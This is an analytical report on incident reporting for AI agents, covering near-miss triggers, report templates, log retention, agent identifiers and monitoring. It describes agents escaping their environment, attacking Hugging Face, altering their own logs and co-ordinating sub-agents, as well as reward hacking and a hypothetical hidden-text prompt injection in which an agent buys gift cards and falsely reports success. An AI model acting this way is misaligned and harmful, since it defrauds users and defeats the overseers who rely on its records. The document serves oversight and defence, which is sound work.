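If the reporting period had started when a team first saw agents on the internet, around 26 May, even the 15-day limit would have expired by about 10 June. But the team apparently did not treat what it saw as an emergency, and neither did the on-call staff who received the alert on 27 June. A duty to report near misses works only if people inside the company recognise them. The law could help by describing the trigger in terms that an engineer can check, such as "an agent reached a network that it had no permission to use". The on-call staff would have found it much harder to judge whether there was "an increased risk of critical harm".

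### Volume, cost and defensive reporting

The most obvious argument against a wider trigger is that regulators would receive too many reports. AI models often misbehave in small ways. One common example is reward hacking, where a model earns a good score without doing the task as its developer intended, perhaps by finding the answer online. OpenAI says reward hacking is present in every current frontier model, and after the incident it searched millions of past runs for misaligned behaviour. If the law treated each case of reward hacking as a near miss, a single company might owe more reports than any agency could read.

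This is a good argument against a vague definition, but a much weaker one against a narrow definition. A regulator could require individual reports only when an agent gets past a control and uses a system or network without permission. OpenAI's published chronology contains roughly four such episodes between late May and late July, counting connected events as one: the internet access in May, the takeover of the internal server, the attack on Hugging Face, and a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own cloud systems on 19 July. RubyGems might be a fifth. Other companies may have more or fewer, and OpenAI's outside critics would probably count differently, but an agency can handle numbers of that order. Companies could report just the total number of ordinary cheating cases once or twice a year.

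An agent's failed attempt to leave its environment would not trigger a report. But a hundred failed attempts in a week might be an important warning, so the periodic totals could include them.

The cost of investigating near misses is a serious objection to requiring companies to report them. METR's investigation took three people six days at OpenAI's offices and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, yet it covered only part of the incident. The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts to examine, so they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. A company that had to do this for every near miss would have a strong reason to define near misses as narrowly as possible.

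But a first report does not have to include the results of an investigation. It can state what happened, when, which systems the agent reached and whether anyone outside the company might be in danger. OpenAI's apology to Australia concerned this point. GovAI would require an independent investigation only when an incident or near miss is serious enough. The laws discussed here apply to companies that develop the most advanced models, and few of these companies are small.

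Defensive reporting can take two forms. A cautious company may report every trivial event so that nobody can accuse it of hiding something, which adds to the volume of reports. A less scrupulous company may have its lawyers write reports that reveal as little as possible, or may monitor its agents less closely. Its safety record would appear better than that of a competitor that monitors its agents carefully.

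METR's report contains some direct evidence of this pressure. The investigators write that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced judgement calls during drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. If independent researchers who took no payment felt this pressure, a company's own staff will surely feel it more.

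GovAI proposes a safe harbour, under which a regulator might, for instance, agree not to fine a company for a failure that it reported promptly and fully, while keeping the power to punish concealment. In the EU, the Commission has stated that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes, but this does not protect the company from a later fine. A safe harbour would let some careless companies avoid fines. Lawmakers could limit this drawback by preserving victims' right to sue, so that a company's early report to a regulator would not prevent Hugging Face from claiming damages. Starting with a small trial, as GovAI proposes, seems sensible because nobody yet knows how AI companies would respond.

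Lawmakers could also leave near misses to voluntary channels. Some leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have already agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the agreement but finds it unclear how exactly it is implemented and used. The agreement also does little for outsiders such as Hugging Face or the Australian government, who need to know that something has happened to their own systems.

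An opinion article in Independent Australia suggests that Australia's AI Safety Institute keep a public register of near misses, publish recurring lessons, and alert other regulators to patterns that cross industries. Existing regulators would set the reporting thresholds for their own fields, so a hospital and a bank could have different thresholds. That may be wise, but an agent that can use any website will act in more than one regulator's field.

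Voluntary reporting works less well when an incident would embarrass someone, and the 2026 record for such incidents is not encouraging. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the attack on the day it found the connection, but Australia waited a month to be told, and the public learned about the RubyGems incident from outsiders. A mixed system, like the one CSET recommends, could require reports when an agent crosses a boundary and accept voluntary reports of everything else.

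Requiring companies to report more kinds of incidents would also create a security problem. A report about a near miss may describe a flaw that attackers could still use against other companies, and a government database of such reports would be an attractive target. Regulators can avoid most of this danger by collecting the technical details only once there is a fix. The first report could state just that a flaw exists and that the software's developer knows about it. OpenAI could have filed such a report on 6 July, when it told the developer of its server software about the flaw, one day after finding the damage.

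## What should a report on an agent incident contain?

A short first report can warn others about a flaw, but it will rarely explain why an agent did what it did. The explanation depends on evidence that can disappear within weeks, so companies need to know beforehand what to record.

In one hypothetical incident, an accountancy firm uses a purchasing agent that a software company built on another company's model. On 2 March, an employee asks the agent to buy printer toner for under $200. The agent opens a shop's web page that contains white text on a white background, which people cannot see. According to the text, the buyer's policy is to pay with gift cards and email the codes to a certain address. The agent buys 40 gift cards at $100 each and emails the codes, which loses the firm $4,000. It then tells the employee that the order has gone through, although it has not bought any toner.

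This kind of attack is a prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material an agent will read. The risk is plausible. *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a warning from six major banks about fraud, privacy and payments.

### Three kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues adapted their framework from methods for investigating human error in fields such as aviation. They sort the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

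A system factor comes from how developers built the agent, so it stays the same wherever people use it. Examples include training data, training methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary software that connects a model to its user and tools. One bad choice can cause a class of incidents. In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of xAI's Grok chatbot led it to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

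Contextual factors are circumstances specific to the incident, such as a vague user request, a tool that gives the agent more access than the job needs, or a web page that contains false or malicious text.

Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent handles its inputs. Ezell and colleagues divide them into four stages, and the toner purchase could have gone wrong at any of them:

1. **Observation.** The agent overlooks the $200 budget.
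2. **Understanding.** It takes the shop's text for the firm's own policy.
3. **Decision-making.** It recognises that the text came from the shop but follows it anyway.
4. **Action execution.** It sets out to buy one gift card and buys 40 by mistake.

These labels describe observable behaviour, and Ezell and colleagues do not assume that agents think like people. They also treat cognitive errors as the last step in a sequence that begins with system and contextual factors. A report containing only "the agent misunderstood a web page" would therefore leave out most of what anyone could fix. The software company could improve its filter for hidden text, and the accountancy firm could lower the limit on its card.

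The categories overlap. For instance, the goal that a developer rewards during training is part of the system but also defines the task. Ezell and colleagues suggest using whichever category best helps to find a remedy.

### Which evidence points to which cause

Ezell and colleagues link each kind of cause to the information that would reveal it. They also distinguish what a company should report from what it should keep in case investigators ask for it.

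| Information | Causes it can reveal | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | All three kinds | Redacted logs, or extracts that are not sensitive | Every input and output of the model and scaffolding, with times and identifiers |
| System documentation and access | Mainly system factors | Exact model and system versions, links to public documents, harmless settings | Change logs, training and test information, and a way to examine the same version |
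| Tool information | Contextual factors | Each tool's name, version, possible actions and access requirements | What the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, errors, and details such as the contents of a shopping cart |

In the activity logs, the user's prompt and outside web pages help identify contextual factors, while the system prompt and scaffolding logs help identify system factors. Cognitive errors appear mainly in the agent's actions and its reasoning trace, the text a model generates as it works through a task.

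Investigators can't rely on a reasoning trace alone, because it does not always match the process that produced the action. They can test it by running the agent again, but *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, warns that suppliers change their models, so a second run is a new experiment rather than a reproduction. A re-run can therefore support an explanation, but it can't replace the original records.

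Those records were not public for the attack on Microsoft's Copilot agent. From the information available, Ezell and colleagues could say only that Copilot may have failed to tell hidden commands from trusted requests, or may have identified them and complied anyway. This is the same distinction as in the toner case, between an error of understanding and an error of decision-making. Better labelling of outside text might fix the first kind of error but do little for the second.

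### Fields for agents under attack

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) focuses on security incidents, in which an attacker compromises an agent. Its two lead authors combined contributions from 23 experts in universities and industry. The experts wrote about their own specialisms and did not necessarily endorse the rest, so the list of 17 elements is a preliminary proposal, not a consensus.

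They would document three things that Ezell and colleagues would not: what the agent reads from and writes to its memory, who delegated each task and which parts of the system trust one another, and how several agents communicate. A planted instruction can stay in the agent's memory after the agent has left the web page, so an investigator who looked only at the conversation in which the money disappeared might never find where the instruction came from.

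Pustozerova and colleagues would also record what an agent could do and what it did. Their list has separate entries for possible and actual autonomy, available and used tools, and the planned and actual arrangement of agents. They compare this with Android apps, which often request more permissions than they use. The two autonomy entries would fix a weakness in the OECD's common format, which records only a system's maximum autonomy.

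The list includes the authentication tokens that an agent used. Because a token can work like a password, a report should identify the token without reproducing it.

### What to ask for first

There is no agreement on which of these fields should be compulsory. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to disagreement about what reports are for. A report could explain an incident, flag it for investigation or help analysts find patterns across many cases, and each purpose requires different information.

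Existing forms differ most on causes. The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate boxes for a product's batch number and firmware version, but only one text box for what went wrong, the effects and the likely cause. It has no box specifically for tools, memory or autonomy. The company gives its conclusions about root causes in the final report, whereas the OECD's 29 criteria include several categories of cause from the start.

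Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, companies must describe the chain of events that led to the incident in their initial report, but can provide the root cause analysis later. They must also record which information they do not yet have.

Waiting is reasonable because the cause of an agent's failure is hard to find. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the "mistake step" as the earliest step whose error ultimately makes the system fail. Automated methods are much better at identifying the agent responsible than at finding that step. In one set-up in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a language model directly screened the records in one part of a benchmark. It identified the right agent in 53% of cases but the right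 step in only 19%.

Human investigators with full access may do better, but probably not within a few days. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that agents can also fail without any error message. The toner agent, for example, told the employee that everything had gone well.

Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that doesn't require a first report to state a definite cause. Such a requirement would force companies to guess, and blaming "user error" would be convenient for them. Under the template, reporters describe what the system did without explaining it, then list suspected factors separately, with "unknown" as an acceptable answer. They also mark dates and the number of people affected as known, estimated or unknown.

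The best facts to make compulsory are those that the company can find quickly and outsiders usually can't. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 public records of agent-related events. The sources gave too little detail to properly analyse the agents' tool privileges, the size of financial losses or how well safeguards performed. A form could cover all three with a few tick boxes and a number.

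Whoever files the report should also state whether an attacker was involved, without assuming that one was. In 92 of the records that Kumar and colleagues collected, something went wrong without an attacker triggering it. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes.

### The initial report on the toner case

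The accountancy firm's bookkeeper notices the payments on 4 March, and the software company files a report the next day. None of the laws in the previous section clearly requires a report about a $4,000 loss, so the report is voluntary. It broadly follows Sidhu and colleagues' template but adds fields for tools and autonomy.

| Field | Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Type and dates | Initial report. Payments from 10:14 to 10:21 on 2 March (known). Discovery on 4 March (known). | Which logs to preserve |
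| What the agent did | An employee requested toner for under $200. The agent bought 40 gift cards at $100 each and emailed the codes to an outsider. | That a cognitive error probably occurred, but not at which stage |
| Harm | One firm lost $4,000 (known). Other victims: unknown. | Severity, not cause |
| Versions | Version 5.3 of the agent, plus the exact model version | System factors, if other incidents involve the same versions |
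| Tools and permissions | Browser, email, and a company card with a $5,000 monthly limit | A contextual factor: more access than the task needed |
| Autonomy | By design, the agent asks before any payment over $200. In practice, it never asked. | A system or contextual factor: a faulty safeguard or an unsuitable setting |
| Suspected cause | Instructions from an attacker on a shop's web page (unconfirmed) | A contextual factor |
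| Evidence | The company has stopped automatic deletion of the relevant logs | Whether a later report can explain the incident |

The autonomy field helps explain how the agent could spend $4,000 without asking anyone. Each payment was below the $200 threshold for approval. A form with only a checkbox for "human approval required" would have recorded the safeguard without showing this gap.

However, this evidence makes the malicious web page look like the only cause. The software company might block that shop, declare the problem solved and leave its other customers exposed to similar pages.

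### The follow-up report

Three weeks later, on 26 March, the company reports what it has found. It has also rerun the agent in a sandbox, with a copy of the page and a card that could not spend real money.

| Field | Finding | Cause it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | The saved copy contains the hidden text about gift cards | Contextual: malicious information |
| Scaffolding log | The filter for hidden text checked the page and let it through | System: a faulty safeguard |
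| Change log | The company replaced the filter on 24 February. The old version removes the text, but the new one does not. | System: a recent update |
| Reasoning trace | The agent refers to the text as "our purchasing policy" | Cognitive: an error of understanding |
| Re-runs | The agent bought gift cards in 16 of 20 trials. With a label marking the text as the shop's, it did so in one of 20. | Cognitive: further evidence of an error of understanding |
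| Payment log | The spending check looked at each payment separately and ignored the total | System: a badly designed safeguard |
| Memory | The agent saved the gift-card rule as one of the firm's preferences | Contextual: false information that could cause a repeat |
| Corrective action | The company restored the old filter, added a daily spending limit and copied the saved rule before deleting it | All three, if the same attack now fails |

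According to the findings, a faulty update let the attacker's text reach the model, the agent mistook it for the firm's policy, and a badly designed spending check let all 40 payments through. An overly high card limit made the loss larger.

The re-runs matter because the reasoning trace alone could be misleading. If the agent had recognised the text as the shop's and complied anyway, labelling it should have made little difference. The test does not prove what happened on 2 March, but it makes it much more likely that the agent misunderstood whose text it was than that it knew and made a bad decision. The filter is easier to test because it is ordinary software that should always give the same result for the same page.

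The memory entry is easy to overlook. If the company had fixed the filter but left the saved rule in place, the agent might have bought gift cards again the next time someone needed paper.

### The evidence to keep

The two reports contain short findings without the material behind them. An investigator who doubted a finding, or a court deciding who should pay, would need the original material.

| Evidence | Who probably has it | What it could establish |
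|---|---|---|
| Complete prompts, pages, tool calls and outputs | Software company | All three kinds of cause |
| Full reasoning trace | Software company or model developer | The stage of the cognitive error |
| The web page exactly as the agent received it | Software company | A contextual factor, even if the shop has since changed the page |
| The agent's memory before and after | Software company | When the false rule entered, a contextual factor |
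| Both filter versions and the code of the spending check | Software company | System factors |
| Access to the same model version, and records of its training | Model developer | System factors behind the misunderstanding |
| The agent's settings and permissions | Accountancy firm | Who chose the $200 rule, a contextual or system factor |
| Card and order records | Payment provider and shop | What the agent really bought, as a check on its own log |

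Payment records would show what happened to the money, but not why. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) makes this point about Google's Agent Payments Protocol. If someone disputes a transaction, the protocol's records can show what information each participant received, but they don't help when an agent buys something its user did not approve.

No single company holds all the information in the table, and some of it may become available only after a formal request. CSET therefore recommends an independent investigative agency to uncover facts that those reporting an incident may not have access to when they file.

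### When several agents take part

The case would be harder if the software company had used one agent to read web pages and another to pay. The reading agent could have included the gift-card rule in an ordinary order, and the paying agent could have carried it out correctly.

When an incident involves several agents, Sidhu and colleagues would have the reporter fill in the system fields for each and mark one as the main contributor. They leave open how much detail to require about the others. It isn't obvious which agent to mark when the fault lies in how components interact, which Pustozerova and colleagues warn can happen even if every component performs as expected.

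It would be more useful to require reports to set out the chain of delegation, from the employee's request to the last payment. Each entry would state who or what passed on an instruction, under whose authority, and what it contained. An investigator could then see where an agent began treating the shop's text as an instruction, without first deciding which agent was to blame.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the job of assembling that chain to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that co-ordinates the agents. This works if one company runs all the agents, but less well if the shop has its own sales agent, because the buyer and the seller then keep separate records and neither controls the whole exchange. Their clocks may also differ, and an error of a few seconds could make a payment appear to come before the instruction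 that caused it.

### How long to keep the logs

Companies may not normally keep inputs and outputs long enough for some attacks. According to Ezell and colleagues, in May 2025 Anthropic stored them for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt for no retention, except where the law required it.

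Keeping logs for thirty days would have been enough in the toner case, because the bookkeeper noticed the payments after two days. But suppose the agent had read the shop's page on 10 January, saved the false rule in its memory and first acted on it on 2 March. The January log would have been gone by then. Investigators would find the rule in the agent's memory, but they might not find the page it came from.

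The EU AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that this may be too short if an attacker compromises an agent gradually, and that the Act does not specify log fields for tool calls, memory or delegation. An agent that buys office supplies probably isn't a high-risk system, so the requirement wouldn't apply to it. The EU's code of practice sets a longer period of five years, but this covers the documentation that a company gathers about a serious incident, so it doesn't help if the company deleted the logs before anyone noticed a problem.

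Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep logs for a default period and extend it when an incident needs investigation. They would also keep logs longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, for example when an agent has access to accounts for online purchases.

A company could also keep different records for different lengths of time. It might delete full web pages and conversations after six months but keep a list of payments, software versions and changes to memory for two years. The list would not explain every incident, but it takes up less space and reveals less about people. If each memory entry included the address of the web page it came from, investigators of the January attack would at least know which page to examine.

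### Privacy and trade secrets

If the accountancy firm's purchasing agent uses an employee's browser and email, its log may include clients' names and tax documents as well as purchases. EU data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, but before an incident nobody knows which data an investigator will need.

Separating the report from the retained evidence only partly resolves this conflict. The report on the toner case doesn't need the employee's name or any client's documents, but the complete log may contain both, so the company has to restrict who can open it. Replacing names with codes helps, but Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymised data.

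Published reports need even less detail. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest replacing free text with categories broad enough for each to contain several incidents. A public database could list the toner case as "financial loss of $1,000 to $10,000, prompt injection, purchasing agent". It would leave out the exact date and the 40 gift cards, which might let a client recognise the firm. But categories that are too broad would hide the faulty spending check, which other companies most need to know about.

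Trade secrets require a similar division. The software company can report that its filter failed and name the version without publishing the code. Ezell and colleagues suggest that investigators of severe incidents could examine sensitive systems at the developer's offices or through special access.

Companies that fear exposure may report less. Pustozerova and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a case where such concerns led to under-reporting. They contrast it with EU aviation law, which combines compulsory and voluntary reports, treats the people who report non-punitively, and requires authorities to remove identifying details. However, aviation reports often come from pilots and other staff, and it may be harder to disguise a company that sells one of only a few widely used agents.

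### Attacks on the reporting system

The experts also worried that attackers could exploit the reports. Someone could provoke an incident at a company to make it disclose confidential information. If the software company had to publish its filter's code after every prompt injection, a competitor or criminal could obtain the code by creating one malicious web page.

Even if only totals were published, an attacker could still submit carefully chosen false reports, watch how the totals changed and work out details of somebody else's incident. Requiring reporters to identify themselves to the authority would make this harder, but it might discourage some honest reports.

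Attackers who know which fields a company records can try to leave no trace in them, and a compromised agent might alter its own log. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore want records that resist tampering.

Companies may also use agents to write or analyse reports. The hidden text from the shop's page belongs in the evidence, but an agent that summarises the evidence could follow the instructions in that text. It could also include confidential material in a report that the company then sends out. A person should check such a report before filing it, and the agent that drafts it should not have access to email or a company card.

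## Can anyone see and attribute what agents do?

The accountancy firm that lost $4,000 at least knew that it was using an agent and which company had supplied it, but people affected by an agent's actions often know neither. In another invented case, a dental practice opens on Monday to find that someone has reserved all 40 free appointments for the week under slightly different names. A patient had asked an agent for the earliest appointment, and the agent held every slot while it compared them.

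The practice can see 40 bookings and some technical details about the browser. It can't tell whether a person or a program made the bookings, let alone whose program it was. The company behind the agent has no reason to think anything went wrong. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes the same problem in cases of deliberate abuse. When an agent runs a romance scam, for example, the victims see only the character they are chatting with, so they have no direct way to find the person responsible.

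In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) proposed three measures that could help: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. They wanted more research into all three, including the harm they could do, before they became compulsory. The paper uses "deployer" for the company that runs an agent and offers it to users, which the OECD would often call an application developer. "Operator" is a less ambiguous term.

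### Agent identifiers

An agent identifier shows that an agent took part in an interaction, and sometimes which agent it was. It can be a watermark in an image or a line of text attached to a request to a website. Chan and colleagues suggest linking it to an "agent card" that lists the underlying model, the agent's permissions and the people and companies responsible. If a regulator received complaints about a financial scam, it could use the identifier on the payments to find the card, then ask the operator to investigate the agent or shut it down.

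The best-developed version for websites is Web Bot Auth, which lets agents and other automated programs sign their requests. Its specification, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a body that sets technical standards for the internet. The method has four steps:

1. The operator creates a secret key and a matching public key, and publishes the public one at a web address it controls.
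2. The agent signs its request with the secret key and includes the web address.
3. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the website can record the address and decide how to treat the agent.

An impostor can copy an agent's name, but can't produce a new valid signature without the secret key. Even so, a signature is fairly weak evidence about an incident. Meunier and Major point out that a signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator can also abandon one address and start again at another.

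The signature must cover the website's domain, but it doesn't have to cover the contents of the request. If it covers only the domain, the dental practice could show which operator's agent had contacted its site, but the signature alone wouldn't prove that the agent had submitted the 40 bookings. Operators can sign the contents too, and they probably should for bookings and payments.

The website records the identifier, but usually only the operator can link it to a user. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a partial remedy from Cloudflare, which protects websites and sells tools for managing this kind of traffic. Cloudflare's "Hashed User ID" is a code that stands for one account behind a shared agent. The practice could use it to block the patient's agent without blocking everyone else who uses the same product.

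Adoption of request signing has grown since the end of 2025, when Staufer and colleagues found that only one of the 30 agents they studied, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. Seven published stable names and network addresses that a website could check. For 21, they found no documentation that the agent disclosed by default that it was an AI.

*Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) lists several large companies that now sign requests. Google signs some of its requests and calls its system experimental. Amazon's service for hosting agents uses Amazon's own key, so a website may learn that an agent runs on the service but not which business it works for. Amazon plans to add separate keys for customers. Visa and Mastercard have built schemes for agent payments on the same foundation.

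Meta apparently began signing requests from its Muse agent around 12 October 2026, without announcing it. The evidence comes from a researcher at DataDome, which sells bot detection. The researcher still saw signatures on only a relatively small number of Meta's requests (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*).

Official standards are further behind. In February 2026, NIST published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a November talk about NIST's next steps.

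Signing is voluntary, and the people with most to hide have the least reason to do it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues more broadly that anyone who may have to answer for an AI's actions will prefer, all else equal, that those actions be hard to trace. The best way to counter this is probably for banks and booking sites to accept signed agents and turn others away. Honest operators would then sign for commercial reasons.

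### Real-time monitoring

Real-time monitoring software checks an agent's activity as it happens and flags or blocks anything suspicious. The operator can run it, and so can the website or tool the agent is using. Because the software has to act immediately, Chan and colleagues think it works best for clear rules, such as spending caps, limits on permissions and bans on sending out sensitive data. A rule against holding more than two appointments for one patient would have stopped the dental agent at its third booking. The operator could then have paused the agent until the patient confirmed the request, the way a bank holds an unusual payment.

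Software can monitor an agent's activity without anyone storing it. Keeping no record is good for privacy, but it leaves investigators little evidence if the software misses something.

It is hard to say how many operators monitor their agents. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and correspondence, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. They found that 12 agents offered no usage monitoring or only notified users who reached a limit. For many of the agents sold to businesses, they couldn't tell whether anyone could monitor individual runs.

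Monitoring also helps only if someone is able to intervene and does so. Twenty of the agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that act autonomously had none. At OpenAI, a monitoring tool flagged the unusual activity two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but staff let the test continue.

### Activity logs

Both operators and websites can keep activity logs. The operator's log can show what the user asked for and how the agent responded, while a website's log shows what reached the site. In the dental case, an investigator would need the practice's records to see the damage and the operator's log to see that the patient had asked for one appointment.

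Agents should, in principle, be easier to investigate than people. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can design them to produce detailed records automatically, which no human employee does. But access to those records varies. Staufer and colleagues found that ten of the 30 agents gave users a detailed trace of their actions and reasoning, while another six showed a summary of the reasoning without detailed records of tool use. The companies may well keep more than they show, unless a business customer has opted for no retention, but a user who wants to report an incident has only what is on the screen.

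### Too many records, and some false ones

A complete set of logs can be too large for people to read, as METR's investigators found with the Hugging Face transcripts. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the agents in them had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. METR used AI agents for much of the reading, and those agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis.

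One of these agents left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, and in one case failed to make clear that the agent's behaviour was malicious. The analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. The investigators still judged that they could not have done the work in the time available without AI.

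Using another developer's model would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but that model could still make ordinary mistakes. Comparing records from different sources is a better safeguard. METR picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It estimated that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. But many transcripts had small gaps, so METR put its coverage of the agents' activity on the message board at a bit over 90%.

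Agents had also altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. A log is reliable only to the extent that the agent is kept from changing it, so operators should record actions from outside the agent's environment and store the log where the agent has no permission to write. It is safer still if somebody else holds a second copy. If the dental agent's log showed one booking and the practice's showed 40, an investigator would at least know that something was wrong.

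### Harm from many agents at once

Suppose 40 patients each use a different agent, and each agent holds one spare appointment in case a better one falls through. The practice is again fully booked, but no agent has broken a sensible rule. An operator checking its own log would find only one patient with two appointments.

Chan and colleagues give similar examples from finance. One agent quickly moving money between accounts may be harmless, but thousands doing so together could overload a system. They suggest using identifiers to track groups of agents and raising an alarm when their combined activity crosses a threshold. Prices that move together could be a warning sign of price-fixing. Such monitoring is feasible when one operator runs all the agents. When different operators run them, only the website, bank or exchange they all use is likely to see the pattern, and it can count the agents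 only if they identify themselves.

In the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, the agents knowingly worked together. METR sampled 30 of them and found that nine had received work that traced back to a single co-ordinating agent. Someone who read just one of those nine transcripts might see a narrow technical task and not learn its purpose. Chan and colleagues add that there was no reliable way to tell when an agent had created further agents, which makes it harder to know how many logs an investigator needs.

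There is little evidence so far that many agents acting at once have accidentally caused a large incident. In *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Stein (2026) discusses the risk that many financial agents withdraw money at once and cause a kind of bank run, but describes structural risks like this as mostly theoretical so far. That may be true, but such an incident would be unusually easy to miss.

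### Agents that look like people

What a website can detect depends partly on where the agent runs. When an agent runs on its operator's servers, the website may see the agent but not the person behind it, which is Cloudflare's complaint. When an agent works in its user's own browser, the website may recognize the user without detecting that an agent is acting. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital, warns that such an agent may be indistinguishable from an ordinary logged-in customer.

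Some developers make their agents look more like human users. Staufer and colleagues found six agents that presented themselves as something like an ordinary Chrome browser and connected from home or local network addresses. Browser Use's developer advertises that the agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human". Amazon has threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent.

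There can be innocent reasons for this. A website may not display properly for an unfamiliar browser, and a customer may feel entitled to use whatever software they like. But as a result, whoever writes an incident report may blame a customer for something an agent did. A customer who regrets a purchase can also blame an agent that never existed.

Loosemore advises services to check the identity of agents that declare themselves, but to protect important actions regardless of who or what takes them. A service can set a spending cap, ask the person to confirm, send a receipt and make the action easy to undo. The dental practice could allow one booking per patient and confirm it by text message. This would have prevented the harm without anyone having to detect an agent. It would help less with reporting, because the practice still couldn't tell how many of its problems involved agents.

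Chan and colleagues consider stronger checks, such as requiring proof of a human identity before high-risk actions. They acknowledge that an agent might forge or steal identity documents. The checks would also burden everyone who books their own dentist's appointment online, so they make more sense for large bank transfers.

### Agents with no company behind them

The measures so far mostly assume that a company runs the agent. But anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers that make it work, and run an agent on their own computer. The developer then receives no logs and cannot switch the agent off. The user may be the only person who could report an incident, and may not know that one has occurred.

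The table shows how the dental practice's chances change with the place where the agent runs.

| Where the agent runs | What the practice sees | Who else could explain the bookings |
|---|---|---|
| On an operator's servers, with signed requests | The operator's web address, and perhaps a code for the user | The operator, if it kept logs |
| On an operator's servers, without signatures | A network address, and perhaps an ordinary-looking browser | The operator, once someone has worked out which one it is |
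| In the patient's browser, using a company's model | An ordinary patient | The patient, the agent's supplier and perhaps the model developer |
| On the patient's computer, using an open-weight model | An ordinary patient | Only the patient, if the software kept a log |

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that reporting should cover all the companies and people involved in putting a model to use. Their memo, written for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, responds to New York's RAISE Act, which defines frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them. Matias and Zhang would look instead at an agent's autonomy, its tools and where people use it. Their most worrying example is a June 2026 experiment at the University of Toronto that showed publicly available models running locally could power a worm, a program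 that spreads from one computer to another. Anyone who released such a worm would not report it.

Nobody knows how many agents of this kind exist. The closest thing to a count is Stein's study of 177,436 publicly available tools for agents, created between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them use the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to software and data. Stein sorted the tools by what they let an agent do and estimated their popularity from download figures, where available.

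Tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a whole browser, went from 41% to 50%. The number of software packages that let agents make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

These figures show what people are equipping agents to do, but not what the agents did. A downloaded tool may never run, and Stein had to assume that each download meant one use of every tool in the package. The study leaves out companies' private tools. It also can't show what people do with general-purpose tools, so it becomes less informative as those tools spread. Downloads also don't show whether an agent runs on an open-weight or commercial model.

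The method is better as an early warning. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added their own. A regulator that saw payment tools multiplying could start asking banks about agents before the first serious incident. Stein's monitoring was part of a trial with the UK's financial authorities for roughly that purpose. The method would stop working if agents began to build their own tools as needed.

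Chan and colleagues suggest two groups that could still require identifiers or logs. Cloud computing companies could ask customers who appear to run very large numbers of agents to prove that they use them. This might catch a scam with thousands of agents, but not one agent running on a home computer. Banks and other services could refuse agents without a trusted identifier, although an agent could get around this by using the ordinary website as a person would.

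A gentler option is for developers of agent frameworks, the software that turns a model into an agent, to switch on local logging and identifiers by default. Seven of the 30 products in Staufer and colleagues' index have an open-source framework. Many private users would probably leave these defaults on. Chan and colleagues also suggest that courts or regulators could take such measures into account when deciding a user's liability. These measures would not stop criminals, but they would help in cases such as a well-meaning patient's agent booking 40 appointments.

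### The surveillance objection

If agents do much of what people now do online, a record of an agent's activity is close to a record of its user's life. The dental agent's log would contain health information, and the same agent might also read the patient's email and pay the rent. Chan and colleagues warn that agents could be easier to watch than people, because one company may handle everything an agent does. Governments or operators could abuse that access.

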